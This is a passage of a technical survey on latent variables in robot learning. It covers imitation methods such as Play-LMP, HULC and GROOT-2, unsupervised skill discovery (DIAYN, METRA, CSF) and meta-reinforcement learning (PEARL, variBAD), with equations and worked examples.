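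Actions can end up in z even when they are left out of the encoder's input. In GROOT-2, Cai and colleagues leave them out on the ground that the observations reveal them. But if the observations reveal the actions, the encoder can infer them from successive frames and store them in z.

Li and colleagues and Hausman and colleagues dispense with an encoder for whole trajectories. Both use adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator network learns to tell recorded state–action pairs from those that the policy produces, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the discriminator can't tell apart. A policy can succeed at this while ignoring z. Both methods therefore add another network, Q, which predicts z from a single state–action pair, and they reward the policy when Q is right. On average, this reward sets a floor under the mutual information:

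$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log Q(z\mid s,a)\right]+H(z)\;\le\; I(z;s,a),$$

where H(z) is the entropy of the code's fixed prior.

Without the extra reward, Hausman and colleagues' simulated arm went to only one of two targets, whatever the value of z. A simulated two-legged walker jumped for all three values of z, although the demonstrations also included running forwards and backwards. With the reward, each value produced a different one of the three behaviours.

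Q works from single pairs, which limits what it can recover. In the two-door example, the pairs from steps one to four are the same for both doors. Even a perfect Q is right on only half of those four by chance, on average, and on all of the remaining six, for an accuracy of 80%. Li and colleagues tested Q on recordings of a driver overtaking another car on the left or the right, and it identified the side for 81.9% of pairs. A network trained with the correct labels reached only 90.8%, so some pairs probably contain little evidence of the side.

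The reward also favours any difference that Q can detect, whether or not the demonstrators differed in that way. Hausman and colleagues gave a two-valued z to an arm with one target, which all the demonstrations reached in one consistent way. The trained arm still took different routes to the target for the two values. The reward for distinguishable behaviour produced this difference, which they present as discovering different ways to accomplish a task. The variable therefore described what the policy could do, and is no evidence that the demonstrator chose between routes.

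### How long z stays fixed

If the decoder can see the walker's position, a z that covers only steps six to ten of the walk has nothing left to encode, while one that covers steps four to six can encode the turn. But if the model redraws z every few steps, successive draws need not agree, so a purpose that lasts for the whole walk has to come from another source. In Play-LMP, the user supplies it as a picture. In one of Hausman and colleagues' tests, the experimenters supplied it by changing z by hand once the gripper had grasped a block, which switched the robot from grasping to pushing.

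Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction*, keep a single z for the whole episode. Their training data consist of trajectories, each with its return y, the sum of all the rewards in the episode. They don't use the reward at each step. The model is

$$p(\tau,y,z)=p(z)\,p(\tau\mid z)\,p(y\mid z),$$

and it has three parts:

- The *prior* draws a vector $z_0$ from a standard normal distribution and passes it through a network to obtain z. The distribution of z can therefore take a complicated shape.
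- The *trajectory generator* is a Transformer that receives z and a limited number of recent states and actions, and outputs a single Gaussian over the next action.
- The *return predictor* is a small network that takes z alone and outputs a Gaussian over y.

Three features of this design require z to carry information about the trajectory. The generator's window holds between 16 and 64 steps in the robot and maze tasks, while an episode can last 1,000, so any information needed for longer than the window has to be in z. A single Gaussian can't represent a choice between two distinct actions, so z has to indicate which one to take. And z is the return predictor's only input, so it has to carry whatever distinguishes high-return trajectories from low-return ones. If the red door gives a reward of 1 and the blue door gives 0, z has to indicate which door the agent chose.

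There is no encoder. For each recorded trajectory, the training procedure searches for suitable values of $z_0$ by Langevin dynamics, a method for sampling from a distribution by following its gradient with added noise:

$$z_0^{k+1}=z_0^{k}+s\,\nabla_{z_0}\log p(z_0^{k}\mid\tau,y)+\sqrt{2s}\,\epsilon^{k}.$$

Here k counts the updates, s is the step size and ε is fresh standard normal noise. The gradient moves $z_0$ towards values that better explain the trajectory and its return, and the noise keeps the samples from all settling at one peak. By Bayes' rule, the gradient is the sum of three terms, which reflect how probable $z_0$ is under the normal distribution, how well z predicts the return, and how well z helps predict each step from the recent ones. The third term adds up evidence from every stretch of the episode, including stretches too far apart for the Transformer to process together.

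Kong and colleagues typically start z from random noise and update it 15 times. This is too slow for long episodes, so there they start from the value found in the previous round of training and update it twice. They then adjust the three networks as if the sampled z had been observed, and repeat. Sampling z this way avoids the error of an encoder that approximates the posterior badly, but with so few updates the sample is also only approximate.

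To act, the agent needs a z before there is any trajectory. The user names a desired return, and the same procedure samples from

$$p(z_0\mid y)\propto p(z_0)\,p(y\mid z)^{w},$$

with w = 1 in the basic version. The agent then keeps that z until the episode ends. Suppose the two doors are equally common in the recordings, red pays 1, blue pays 0, and the return predictor has a standard deviation of 0.5. A request for a return of 1 makes red 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 88% probable. Raising w to 2 increases this to 98%. If both doors paid the same, the request would favour neither, and the agent would draw a door at random and keep to it.

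Kong and colleagues call z a plan. It is at least a summary of the kind of trajectory that earned a given return, which is closer to an outcome achieved than to a goal. (In a random environment, some of that return may have been luck.)

The main comparison for the Latent Plan Transformer is with Decision Transformer, a sequence model that receives the reward still to come as an input at every step. In a medium-sized maze, where the recorded trajectories ran between random places and seldom reached the goal, the Latent Plan Transformer scored 20.6, or 26.7 with a larger w, and Decision Transformer scored 8.2.

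A test without the prior's network suggests that most of the Latent Plan Transformer's improvement over Decision Transformer comes from its flexible prior. On one set of recordings of a simulated walker, Decision Transformer scored 51.6, the Latent Plan Transformer with a plain normal prior scored 56.9, and the full model scored 72.3. On recordings of a simulated cheetah, the scores were 33.0, 34.7 and 39.6. However, Decision Transformer's walker score varied widely between runs.

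The model did poorly in a large maze with a simulated ant. Kong and colleagues suggest one reason is that 76% of the trajectories in that dataset were one step long. A one-step trajectory has no later steps for z to influence.

### Continuous or discrete

In HULC, Mees and colleagues replaced Play-LMP's Gaussian plan with a discrete z made up of 32 variables, each with 32 possible values. HULC completed five instructions in a row in 28.3% of attempts with the discrete plan and 23.6% with a Gaussian one (standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.6 points over three training runs). Mees and colleagues say it is hard to judge why discrete plans did better, but suggest that they suit abrupt changes in the scene, such as a block disappearing behind a sliding door.

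The KL penalty limits what z carries much more than capacity does, since 32 such variables can hold up to 32 × log 32 ≈ 111 nats, 160 times as much as the choice of door. HULC used β = 0.01, and raising it to 0.1 cut the success rate to 16.2% because the model learned to ignore the plans. Mees and colleagues warn that too low a value also fails, because the proposal network can't keep up with the encoder and the policy then receives plans in use that are unlike any it had in training. They reduced this problem by moving the proposal network toward the encoder faster than the encoder toward the proposal network, and success fell to 21.9% without that adjustment.

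HULC's other inputs mattered at least as much as the form of z. The policy receives the instruction, the plan and the view from a camera on the gripper. Only the networks that produce the plan receive the view from a second camera, which overlooks the whole scene. Giving the policy both views lowered success to 20.1%. This agrees with the rule about what is left for z, since the plan no longer had to convey the wider scene. However, that version also controlled the arm in different coordinates, which may account for the drop. Adding readings of the arm's position lowered success to 18.1%, and Mees and colleagues report that the policy then relied too much on where the arm started.

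In smaller models, the number of possible values does limit what z can capture. Hausman and colleagues' arm reached all four targets when z had four values, but only two when z was a continuous number. The discrete version had an advantage because the experimenters had given it the number of targets.

LADS, the system in *Discrete Latent Plans via Semantic Skill Abstractions* (Jiang, Wang and Lu, 2025), learns a codebook, which is a list of M vectors. The encoder turns a segment of trajectory into a vector, and the model replaces that vector with the nearest codebook entry. A segment can therefore pass at most log M nats to the policy.

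A codebook also helps avoid draws that fall between two plans. In LADS, a high-level policy takes the history and the instruction and outputs a probability for each codebook entry. If the instruction is "open drawer and turn faucet right", some recordings start with the drawer and others with the faucet, and the policy can give a high probability to the entry for each. A network that predicted a single vector might produce one between the two, which could stand for neither plan.

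### Where labels enter

Labels can keep information out of z or put it in, depending on where they enter the model. If the decoder receives the label, z doesn't need to carry the same information. Pertsch, Desai and colleagues (2022) use this deliberately in *Cross-Domain Transfer via Semantic Skill Imitation*. The policy in their system, STAR, receives the current state, a label such as "open the microwave", and z. They state that z represents the information needed to reconstruct the actions that is missing from the label, such as the angle at which the hand approaches the handle.

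STAR's prior is a fixed Gaussian, so copying the label into z would increase the KL penalty for no gain. The separation is therefore cleaner than in Play-LMP, whose prior lets z copy the end state without a KL penalty. It is still imperfect because the label describes only the first step of each segment. If the robot switches from the microwave to the stove within a segment, z has to encode the switch.

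The separation helps when a robot learns from a person. A video of someone cooking shows which skills to use and in what order, but not how a robot arm should hold a door handle. STAR takes guidance on the labels from the human demonstrations and on z from the robot's own earlier data. Less than three minutes of video from a real kitchen sped up learning in a simulated kitchen by hundreds of thousands of practice steps.

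Cai and colleagues use labels for the opposite purpose, to make z encode the task. GROOT-2's policy receives z and the observations so far, but no final state or instruction, so z has to supply any task information missing from the observations. But z may still record the movements instead of the task, as in the Minecraft example.

GROOT-2 resolves this by using labels for some of the recordings, at most half of them in most of the tests. For an unlabelled recording, it trains much as described above, with the video as the encoder's input and a KL penalty. For a labelled recording, it draws z from an encoder that receives only the label, and the policy is trained to reproduce the recorded actions from that z. A further loss term trains the video encoder to give the same z a high probability. Videos and labels with the same meaning should then produce similar values of z.

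On a benchmark in which a simulated arm pushes blocks, GROOT-2 completed 76% of tasks when instructed by video. When trained without the loss on labelled recordings, it completed 10%, copying the arm's path in the video and ignoring the blocks' colours and shapes. With written instructions, success rose from 10% to 65% as the labelled share of the data increased from zero to a quarter, but only from 82% to 83% between a half and four fifths. A moderate share of labelled data was therefore enough to change what z held.

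Some ambiguity remained even with labels. Success was about six points lower with videos than with text. Cai and colleagues suggest that a video of one block moving to another could also be read as showing the block moving to a position relative to something else. Removing the part of the loss computed on unlabelled recordings reduced success with written instructions from 82% to 12%.

In LADS, Jiang and colleagues divide a trajectory into segments of equal length, give each a code, and train a network to predict the instruction from the whole sequence of codes. They use the whole sequence because the individual segments are not labelled. An instruction such as "open drawer and turn faucet right" may cover many segments, and the two tasks may be done in either order. The policy receives only the current state and the code, so the code has to convey the sub-task. In HULC, the policy also receives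 the instruction and could follow it without using the plan. Jiang and colleagues report that LADS outperformed earlier methods in two simulated robot environments, both on the skills in the recordings and on new combinations of them.

### Which designs have lasted

HULC, GROOT-2 and LADS all keep the 2019 arrangement of an encoder that receives the future, a prior that doesn't, and a policy that takes z, but they change the form of z or add language. HULC (Mees and colleagues) and LADS (Jiang and colleagues) replace Gaussian plans with discrete ones, while GROOT-2 still samples z as a standard variational autoencoder does. Unlike the 2017 methods, none of the three trains z adversarially.

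In 2026, Datres and colleagues were still analysing behavioural cloning in terms of an encoder and a KL penalty. Lu and colleagues published driver profiles the same year. These go further than labels do, because the model doesn't have to learn what z represents.

The table lists the designs by what they leave for z.

| Method | Input used to infer z | Decoder's inputs besides z | Duration of z | Left for z to carry |
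|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play-LMP (2019) | Window of observations | Current and final states | 32 steps, about a second | How the arm reaches the final state |
| Latent Plan Transformer (2024) | Trajectory and return in training; desired return in use | Recent states and actions | Whole episode | What predicts the return, and anything older than the recent steps |
| InfoGAIL (2017) | Single state–action pairs | Current image, speed and last two actions | Whole run | Any difference detectable in one pair |
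| Multi-modal imitation GAN (2017) | Single state–action pairs | Current state | Until the user changes it | Any difference detectable in one pair |
| SeCTAR (2018) | Sequence of states | Starting state (state decoder); current state (policy decoder) | Fixed number of steps | The route and its end point |
| HULC (2022) | Window of images from two cameras | Gripper camera and instruction, or final image | 20 to 32 steps in training | The wider scene, and how to carry out the instruction |
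| STAR (2022) | States, actions and skill label | Current state and skill label | Fixed number of steps | How to carry out the labelled skill |
| GROOT-2 (2024) | Video, text or return | Observations so far | Whole recording | The task, or the movements if labels are missing |
| LADS (2025) | Segment of trajectory | Current state | Fixed number of steps | The sub-task and how to do it, up to log M nats |

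## Learning skills by acting, without demonstrations

An agent without demonstrations can still learn a trajectory latent from trajectories it generates itself. In skill discovery, the agent draws z from a prior at the start of each episode, keeps it fixed until the end, and chooses actions with a policy π(a | s, z). A second network, the discriminator, predicts z from the states the agent visited. The policy receives a reward when the prediction is good. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and the policy, and uses no task or goal.

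Li et al. and Hausman et al. used a similar network to predict z, but their policies also had to resemble demonstrations. Without demonstrations, z can get its meaning only from the reward, the environment and what the discriminator can detect.

### The reward in DIAYN

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced the method known as DIAYN. They want the states to reveal z, so they maximise the mutual information I(S; Z). They don't want the actions to reveal anything further, since an observer can't see how hard a robot grips a cup that doesn't move, so they subtract I(A; Z | S). They also want varied actions, so they add the entropy H(A | S). (Entropy is the average of −log p, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely.) Writing each mutual information as a difference of entropies cancels H(A | S) and leaves

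$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z).$$

The reinforcement learning algorithm takes care of the last term by paying the policy a small bonus for acting randomly. The first two terms are I(S; Z), which is the average of log p(z | s) − log p(z). Nobody knows p(z | s), the true probability of each skill given a state, so the discriminator q(z | s) takes its place. The substitution can only lower the average, because the difference is a KL divergence:

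$$I(S;Z)-\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\right]=\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z\mid s)\big)\ge 0.$$

This is the bound that Li and colleagues and Hausman and colleagues used, with states in place of state–action pairs. DIAYN uses the bracketed quantity as the reward at every step:

$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z).$$

With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is log 50 ≈ 3.91 for a state that identifies the skill with certainty, 3.22 for one that narrows it down to two, and 0 for one that reveals nothing about it. Subtracting log p(z) matters even when the prior is fixed, because without it the reward would never be positive and the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

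In simulations with DIAYN, a two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips, and a one-legged hopper learned to hop, balance and dive. A four-legged "ant" learned to walk along many different curves, but none of its skills took it in a straight line.

The trained discriminator can also label a recording by choosing the z that makes the recorded states most probable together. Eysenbach and colleagues used this to imitate an expert from states alone. The runner copied standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to copy a handstand. The label is only the nearest skill the agent has learned, which may have little to do with what the demonstrator was trying to do.

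### Why the prior stays fixed

An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learned the distribution of z along with the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues compared a fixed and a learned p(z) by their effective number of skills, exp(H(Z)). A uniform distribution over 50 skills has entropy log 50, so its effective number is 50. If one skill has probability one half and the other 49 share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.64 and the effective number is 14.

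Learning p(z) reduced the effective number of skills about tenfold. The update rule makes the probability of a skill proportional to exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the average of log q(z | s) over the states that the skill visits. A skill that the discriminator recognises with probability 0.9 in every state becomes three times as likely as one it recognises with probability 0.3. The agent then practises the first skill more, which makes it even easier to recognise, and the other skills stop improving.

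However, the effective number of skills depends only on p(z). With a fixed uniform prior over 50 skills, it is always 50, even if the agent stands still under every skill. The tenfold fall with a learned prior shows that the agent practises a narrower set of skills, but it does not measure how different the 50 skills are under a fixed prior. A separate test on 600 imitation tasks gives some evidence about that. The "expert" trajectories came from another training run of DIAYN, and the version with a learned prior imitated them less accurately than the version with a fixed one.

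### Distinguishable skills can be useless

Suppose an agent in the two-door room learns two equally likely skills. One moves it a centimetre to the left at the first step and then keeps it still, and the other does the same to the right. A discriminator given exact positions can distinguish the skills at all ten steps, so each earns 10 × 0.693 = 6.93. If the skills are instead the demonstrators' walks to the red and blue doors, the states after each of the first four steps are the same for both and earn nothing, while the remaining six earn 6 × 0.693 = 4.16. The useless one-centimetre moves therefore get a higher reward than the walks to the doors.

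The calculation leaves out the bonus for random actions, which DIAYN includes to prevent this. Random steps would blur a gap of one centimetre, so skills that act randomly have to move further apart to remain distinguishable. But the bonus can't be very large. In a test with a point moving in a box, raising the bonus's weight at first made the skills cover more of the box, and raising it further made them hard to tell apart.

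Even an optimal set of skills need not reflect what the states contain. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, without the bonus, two skills in a square grid reach the optimum if each covers half of the cells. Splitting the grid into top and bottom is therefore as good as splitting it into left and right, whatever is in the cells.

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the problem is severe in practice, because neural networks easily detect tiny numerical differences and the resulting skills often differ only in these. *Task Adaptation from Skills* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) finds in a theoretical analysis that both diversity and separability of skills are critical for adapting them to later tasks.

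One remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave it only the ant's centre of mass, the skills became more useful for walking between waypoints. In the two-door room, a discriminator that receives only which door the agent reached, if any, would give no reward for the shuffle. Whoever chooses that input also decides in advance what z can represent.

### Rewarding distance

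Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) trace the weakness to mutual information itself, which measures whether two sets of states overlap but not how far apart they are. Their method, METRA, measures the distance from one state to another as the smallest number of time steps needed to get there. This also works for camera images, where the numerical difference between two pictures may mean little.

METRA learns a map φ from states to vectors and trains the policy to move through this map in the direction z:

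$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^{\top}z\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le 1\text{ for neighbouring states.}$$

The terms of the sum cancel in pairs, leaving only the displacement from the first state to the last, measured along z. Each step can cover at most one unit, so the displacement can't exceed the number of steps between the two states. A skill therefore receives a high total reward only if it reaches states that take many steps to reach.

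For the two-door room, let z be −1 or +1, and suppose the demonstrators' last six steps go straight left or right. The doors are then twelve steps apart, while the two end points of the shuffle are only one step apart. The average reward of a pair of skills is at most half the distance between their end points.

| Pair of skills | DIAYN reward per episode | Highest possible METRA reward |
|---|---|---|
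| Shift one centimetre left or right, then stand still | 6.93 | 0.5 |
| Walk to the doors as the demonstrators did | 4.16 | 6 |
| Walk straight left or right for all ten steps | 6.93 | 10 |

METRA correctly ranks the shuffle last. But it ranks the pair in the bottom row first, and that pair walks as far as possible in opposite directions and may miss both doors. Distance is a better proxy for usefulness than distinguishability, but maximizing it doesn't guarantee useful skills.

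Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated tasks. Only METRA discovered varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that received camera images. The floors were coloured to make the robots' positions easier to infer from the images. The user can also choose z using the map φ, by setting z to the direction of φ(g) − φ(s) to reach a state g from a state s. However, the map treats distance as the same in both directions, which is a poor fit when returning is harder than going.

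### Contrastive successor features

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* that mutual information can largely explain METRA's success after all. They show that the objective METRA uses to learn φ approximates a contrastive loss, which raises the scores of matching pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones. Their own method, contrastive successor features (CSF), uses such a loss directly.

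In CSF, z is a vector of length one, drawn uniformly from all directions. Write Δ = φ(s′) − φ(s) for the change in learned features over one step. The score of a skill is the inner product Δᵀz, which is large when the change points the same way as z. The discriminator turns scores into probabilities:

$$q(z\mid s,s')=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\Delta^{\top}z}}{\mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[e^{\Delta^{\top}z'}\right]}.$$

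For example, if there were only two skills, pointing in opposite directions, a change of length 1 along the first would give it a probability of e / (e + e⁻¹) ≈ 88%, while a change of length 0.1 would give it only 55%. Training φ to predict z as well as possible means minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta^{\top}z\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{\Delta^{\top}z'}\right].$$

The first term pulls each change towards the skill that produced it. The second pushes it away from skills drawn at random.

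The policy's reward is Δᵀz alone, as in METRA. Because this reward is linear in z, the agent can learn a vector of "successor features" ψ(s, a, z), the discounted sum of the feature changes it expects after taking action a. The value of the action is then ψᵀz.

When Zheng and colleagues put the second term back into the reward, so that the policy maximised the full bound on mutual information, the agent failed to discover skills. They think the term discourages exploration. Performance was also very poor when they replaced the inner product with a general network or with a distance between features. With the second term left out and the inner product kept, CSF performed about as well as METRA on most of six simulated tasks. These results support using mutual information to learn φ, but the policy needs a different objective.

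Zheng and colleagues also found that, in practice, METRA enforces its limit on step length only on average. In a trained ant, the mean squared step length was 0.9884, and individual steps varied around that value. The limits in the table above therefore hold for METRA's stated objective but only roughly for the trained system.

### What the identifiability theorem recovers

*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves that CSF can recover the true state of the environment, up to a linear map. The proof relies on the following assumptions, where d is the number of coordinates in the state.

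1. There are finitely many skills, all vectors of length one, and every point in the d-dimensional space is a weighted sum of them with weights adding up to 1. This takes at least d + 1 skills.
2. Every step changes the true state by a vector of length one, and the changes under a given skill cluster around the direction z.
3. Averaged over all skills, changes in every direction are equally common.
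4. The policy is diverse, so an ideal discriminator can work out the skill from two successive states.
5. The discriminator uses the inner product, is flexible enough, and reaches the global minimum of the contrastive loss.
6. The observation varies continuously with the state, and no two states look the same.

The learned features then satisfy φ(o) = As for some matrix A, where o is the observation and s is the true state. The features may mix position with speed, for instance, but the same linear map relates them to the true coordinates everywhere. This leaves much less ambiguity than the general case, where the map can also be nonlinear.

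The assumptions are demanding, since few robots change their state by the same amount at every step or equally often in every direction. Reizinger and colleagues cite histograms from Zheng and colleagues' paper for the second and third assumptions, but those histograms describe features that METRA learned, while the assumptions concern the true states. The fourth assumption is also hard to reconcile with the second, which gives every direction some probability under every skill, so that one step can't identify the skill for certain. Reizinger and colleagues' alternative definition of diversity, that no two skills produce the same distribution of next states, fits the second assumption better.

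Reizinger and colleagues tested the theorem by fitting a linear map from the learned features to the simulator's true state and measuring R², the share of the variation that the map explains. R² was high for three simulated robots whose encoders received the state directly. For a four-legged robot with camera images, R² was still high for the features but more moderate for changes in the features. The image result is more informative, because an encoder that receives the state can reach a perfect R² by copying it. The shortcut connections they added to the encoder to aid identifiability also make copying easier.

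They varied two settings on the ant, whose state has 29 coordinates.

| Setting | Values tried | Effect on R² | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed skills | 3, 5, 10, 29, 100, 500, or fresh draws throughout | Lower with too few skills | Ant covers less ground with too few skills |
| Dimensions of φ and z | 2, 5, 15, 29, 40 | Lower with fewer dimensions than the state | Skills still do well on new tasks with few dimensions |

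Under the first assumption, 29 skills are one too few for the ant, and 100 can be enough. The second row distinguishes learning useful skills from recovering the state. A small φ can't hold the whole state but can still produce useful skills, so success on later tasks is not evidence that the features have recovered the state.

The theorem also assumes a diverse policy. Reizinger and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy policy, which chooses uniformly among all actions whatever the value of z, can't be diverse. Under such a policy, the average feature change from a given starting state is the same vector m for every skill, so the average reward for skill z is mᵀz. Since z is equally likely to point in any direction, these rewards average out to zero, while a policy that moves along z earns a positive amount. The discriminator also can't do better than chance, because the states contain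 no information about z. This result doesn't rule out DIAYN's bonus for random actions, as long as the bonus is small enough that z still influences the policy.

The theorem recovers φ, a description of the environment's state, but it doesn't show that z represents a goal. If φ(o) = As, the reward for skill z is (s′ − s)ᵀAᵀz, which rewards the agent for changing the state in one fixed direction. Suppose the state is a walker's position in a room with a red door on the left and a blue door on the right. The skill that leads to the red door is "keep going left", so if the doors swap colours, the same skill leads to the blue door. The value of z also comes from a random draw, so it doesn't reflect anyone's preference.

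*On the Theory of Skill-based Reinforcement Learning* instead interprets a skill as the best policy for a reward that a latent variable z determines. This interpretation assumes that z stands for something the agent is trying to achieve. In CSF the reward is at least known, because the designers wrote it. But neither the reward nor R² shows whether a trained policy would find another way to go left if a wall blocked its path.

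### Giving skills a human meaning

Rho and colleagues keep METRA's reward but replace its measure of distance with one based on language. Their method works in four steps:

1. A fixed rule writes the robot's state out as a sentence.
2. A language model (GPT-4 Turbo) receives the sentence together with a prompt from the user, and describes the state.
3. A second model turns each description into a vector. The distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors.
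4. Training limits the change in φ between successive states to this distance.

The agent gets no reward for moving between two states that have the same description. The one-centimetre shuffle would get no reward if the model described both positions as "standing near the entrance".

The prompt determines which differences count. In one test, a robot arm started as far as possible from a cube. The model was prompted to describe the distance between the arm and the cube until the cube moved, and then only how far the cube had moved. The skills moved the cube 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as those of the next best method, and DIAYN's skills couldn't manipulate it at all. However, the other methods received the full state with no hint that the cube mattered. The comparison therefore shows that a sentence of human guidance helps a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that language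 is a good measure of distance.

Rho and colleagues also let users choose a skill by describing the result they want, such as a position for the cube. Another network learns to predict z from a description, using states visited in training and the z active at the time. The arm then moved the cube to six positions described in words. Because the network matches descriptions to the skills that led to those states, the words describe z by the outcome it achieved.

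More recently, in *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen and colleagues (2025) built in human preferences by other means. They had a four-legged robot learn skills in separate factors, with symmetry assumptions suited to each factor, and added a style factor and penalties for unsafe movement. The skills transferred from simulation to a real robot without further training, and on later tasks they matched policies trained with hand-written rewards. Cathomen and colleagues say the factors and symmetry make the behaviours interpretable.

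Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, instead change the prior to a mixture of Gaussians and add a reward for curiosity. Their method outperforms a wide range of earlier methods on a standard benchmark. They also tested it without the mixture and confirmed that the mixture was critical to the improvement. A richer prior lets the agent learn more kinds of skill, but it doesn't give any of them a meaning.

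*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts mutual information skill learning to language models. Training a model to solve mathematics and programming problems on the first attempt can make its repeated attempts too similar. UpSkill encourages the attempts to differ, aiming to raise the chance that at least one of k is correct. Because the answers can be checked, measuring this chance shows whether the variety is useful, which a discriminator's accuracy can't show.

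## Inferring hidden dynamics or tasks while acting

When researchers fit z to recordings, the encoder usually receives the whole episode. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has only the steps it has taken so far, and it has to act before it knows z. It can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible value of z given the history.

Suppose a floor is either icy or dry, and the two are equally likely. A step slips half the time on ice and a tenth of the time on a dry floor. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ice after one slip is

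$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.1}\approx0.83 .$$

A second slip raises the probability of ice to 0.96. Each slip multiplies the odds of ice by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each steady step multiplies them by 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. One slip followed by three steady steps gives a probability of 0.46, so more evidence can make the agent less certain.

The belief depends only on the number of slips and steady steps, not their order. Its expected value after the next step also equals its current value. For example, the belief starts at 0.5. The first step slips with probability 0.3, which raises the belief to 0.83, and otherwise the belief falls to 0.36. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5. Both properties are useful for testing trained models.

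### Hidden-parameter decision processes

The floor is a small example of a hidden-parameter Markov decision process, a framework that Doshi-Velez and Konidaris proposed for tasks with the same rewards but different dynamics. The framework is a special case of a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. Inference is easier than in the general case because z stays fixed during a task. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris also assume that the agent knows when a new task begins.

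In their model, each action changes the state by a weighted sum of functions plus noise:

$$s'-s=\sum_k w_k f_k(s,a)+\varepsilon .$$

All tasks share the functions f, which the method learns in advance from a batch of data. Each task has its own weights w, which serve as the latent variable z. If the noise and the prior are Gaussian, the belief over w stays Gaussian, and a short formula updates it at each step. With a single weight and noise variance σ², a step adds f²/σ² to the inverse of the belief's variance. The agent therefore learns most about w in states where w strongly affects the motion.

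On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the method settled on four functions in all five runs. The first was a baseline with the same weight for every pole. The second function's weight rose with both the pole's mass and its length, which makes sense because mass multiplied by length appears throughout the equations of motion. The third function's weight rose with mass alone, and the fourth's varied most between runs. The changes in the cart's position and the pole's angle over one step don't depend directly on mass or length, and the model correctly used only the baseline to predict them. The weights therefore describe the dynamics, but they don't correspond one to one with the quantities that the experimenters varied.

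On a harder task, swinging up a double pendulum, an agent that updated its weights during each episode reached near-optimal performance by the fifth episode, while an agent that started from one average model of all the pendulums took fifteen episodes.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) relaxes the assumption that z is fixed. Here z represents a partner's strategy, which may change during an episode and may affect rewards as well as transitions.

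### PEARL

An agent can use its belief by posterior sampling: it draws one value of z, acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct, and then updates the belief. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, built this into a method called PEARL. Its encoder takes one transition $c_n$ at a time (state, action, reward and next state) and outputs a Gaussian over z. The belief is the product of these Gaussians:

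$$q(z\mid c_{1:N})\propto\prod_{n=1}^{N}\Psi(z\mid c_n).$$

The product of the Gaussians is the same in any order, as it should be when z is fixed. However, each multiplication reduces the variance, so PEARL's belief can't become less certain the way the belief about the floor did after three steady steps.

PEARL trains the encoder through the critic, a network that predicts the total future reward after an action. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards. z therefore encodes what helps predict future reward and can omit physical differences that don't affect it.

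Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on six families of simulated robot tasks. Five families vary the direction, speed or place for which the robot earns a reward, so the latent variable z has to identify the task. The sixth varies the dynamics by randomising a walking robot's physical parameters. PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods. Rakelly and colleagues measured returns and did not test whether z encodes the walker's physical parameters.

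One PEARL experiment tested whether the uncertainty in z matters. A point robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only when close to it. PEARL learned to do this, but a version whose encoder output a single value of z instead of a distribution failed. One random draw of z keeps the robot heading toward one destination for a whole episode, whereas random individual actions tend to cancel out.

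### variBAD

Posterior sampling can waste time. If the goal may be in any of twenty cells, an agent that samples one cell, walks straight to it and then samples another will cross the same ground repeatedly. A Bayes-optimal policy uses the whole belief and explores exactly as much as helps its total reward, so it would search the cells in an efficient order. Computing such a policy exactly is intractable for all but the smallest problems.

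Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, train an approximation. At step t, a recurrent encoder reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ and outputs a mean and a variance for z. The policy receives both numbers, so it can act differently when it is uncertain. Training the encoder and decoder maximises, for every t,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tau_{:t})}\left[\log p(\tau_{:H}\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,q(z\mid\tau_{:t-1})\big),$$

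where H is the last step. The encoder receives only the past, but the decoder has to predict the future as well, given the actions. After one slip on the unknown floor, the encoder would have to output a belief from which the decoder can predict later slips. The KL term uses the previous belief as the prior, so a change of belief costs something unless it improves the predictions.

The best evidence about the content of z comes from a 25-cell grid with a hidden goal. Zintgraf and colleagues used the decoder to read out the predicted probability of a reward in each cell. As the agent visited cells without finding the goal, the predictions for those cells fell to zero. When it found the goal, the variance of z fell close to zero. They illustrate this with an episode they describe as hand-picked but representative.

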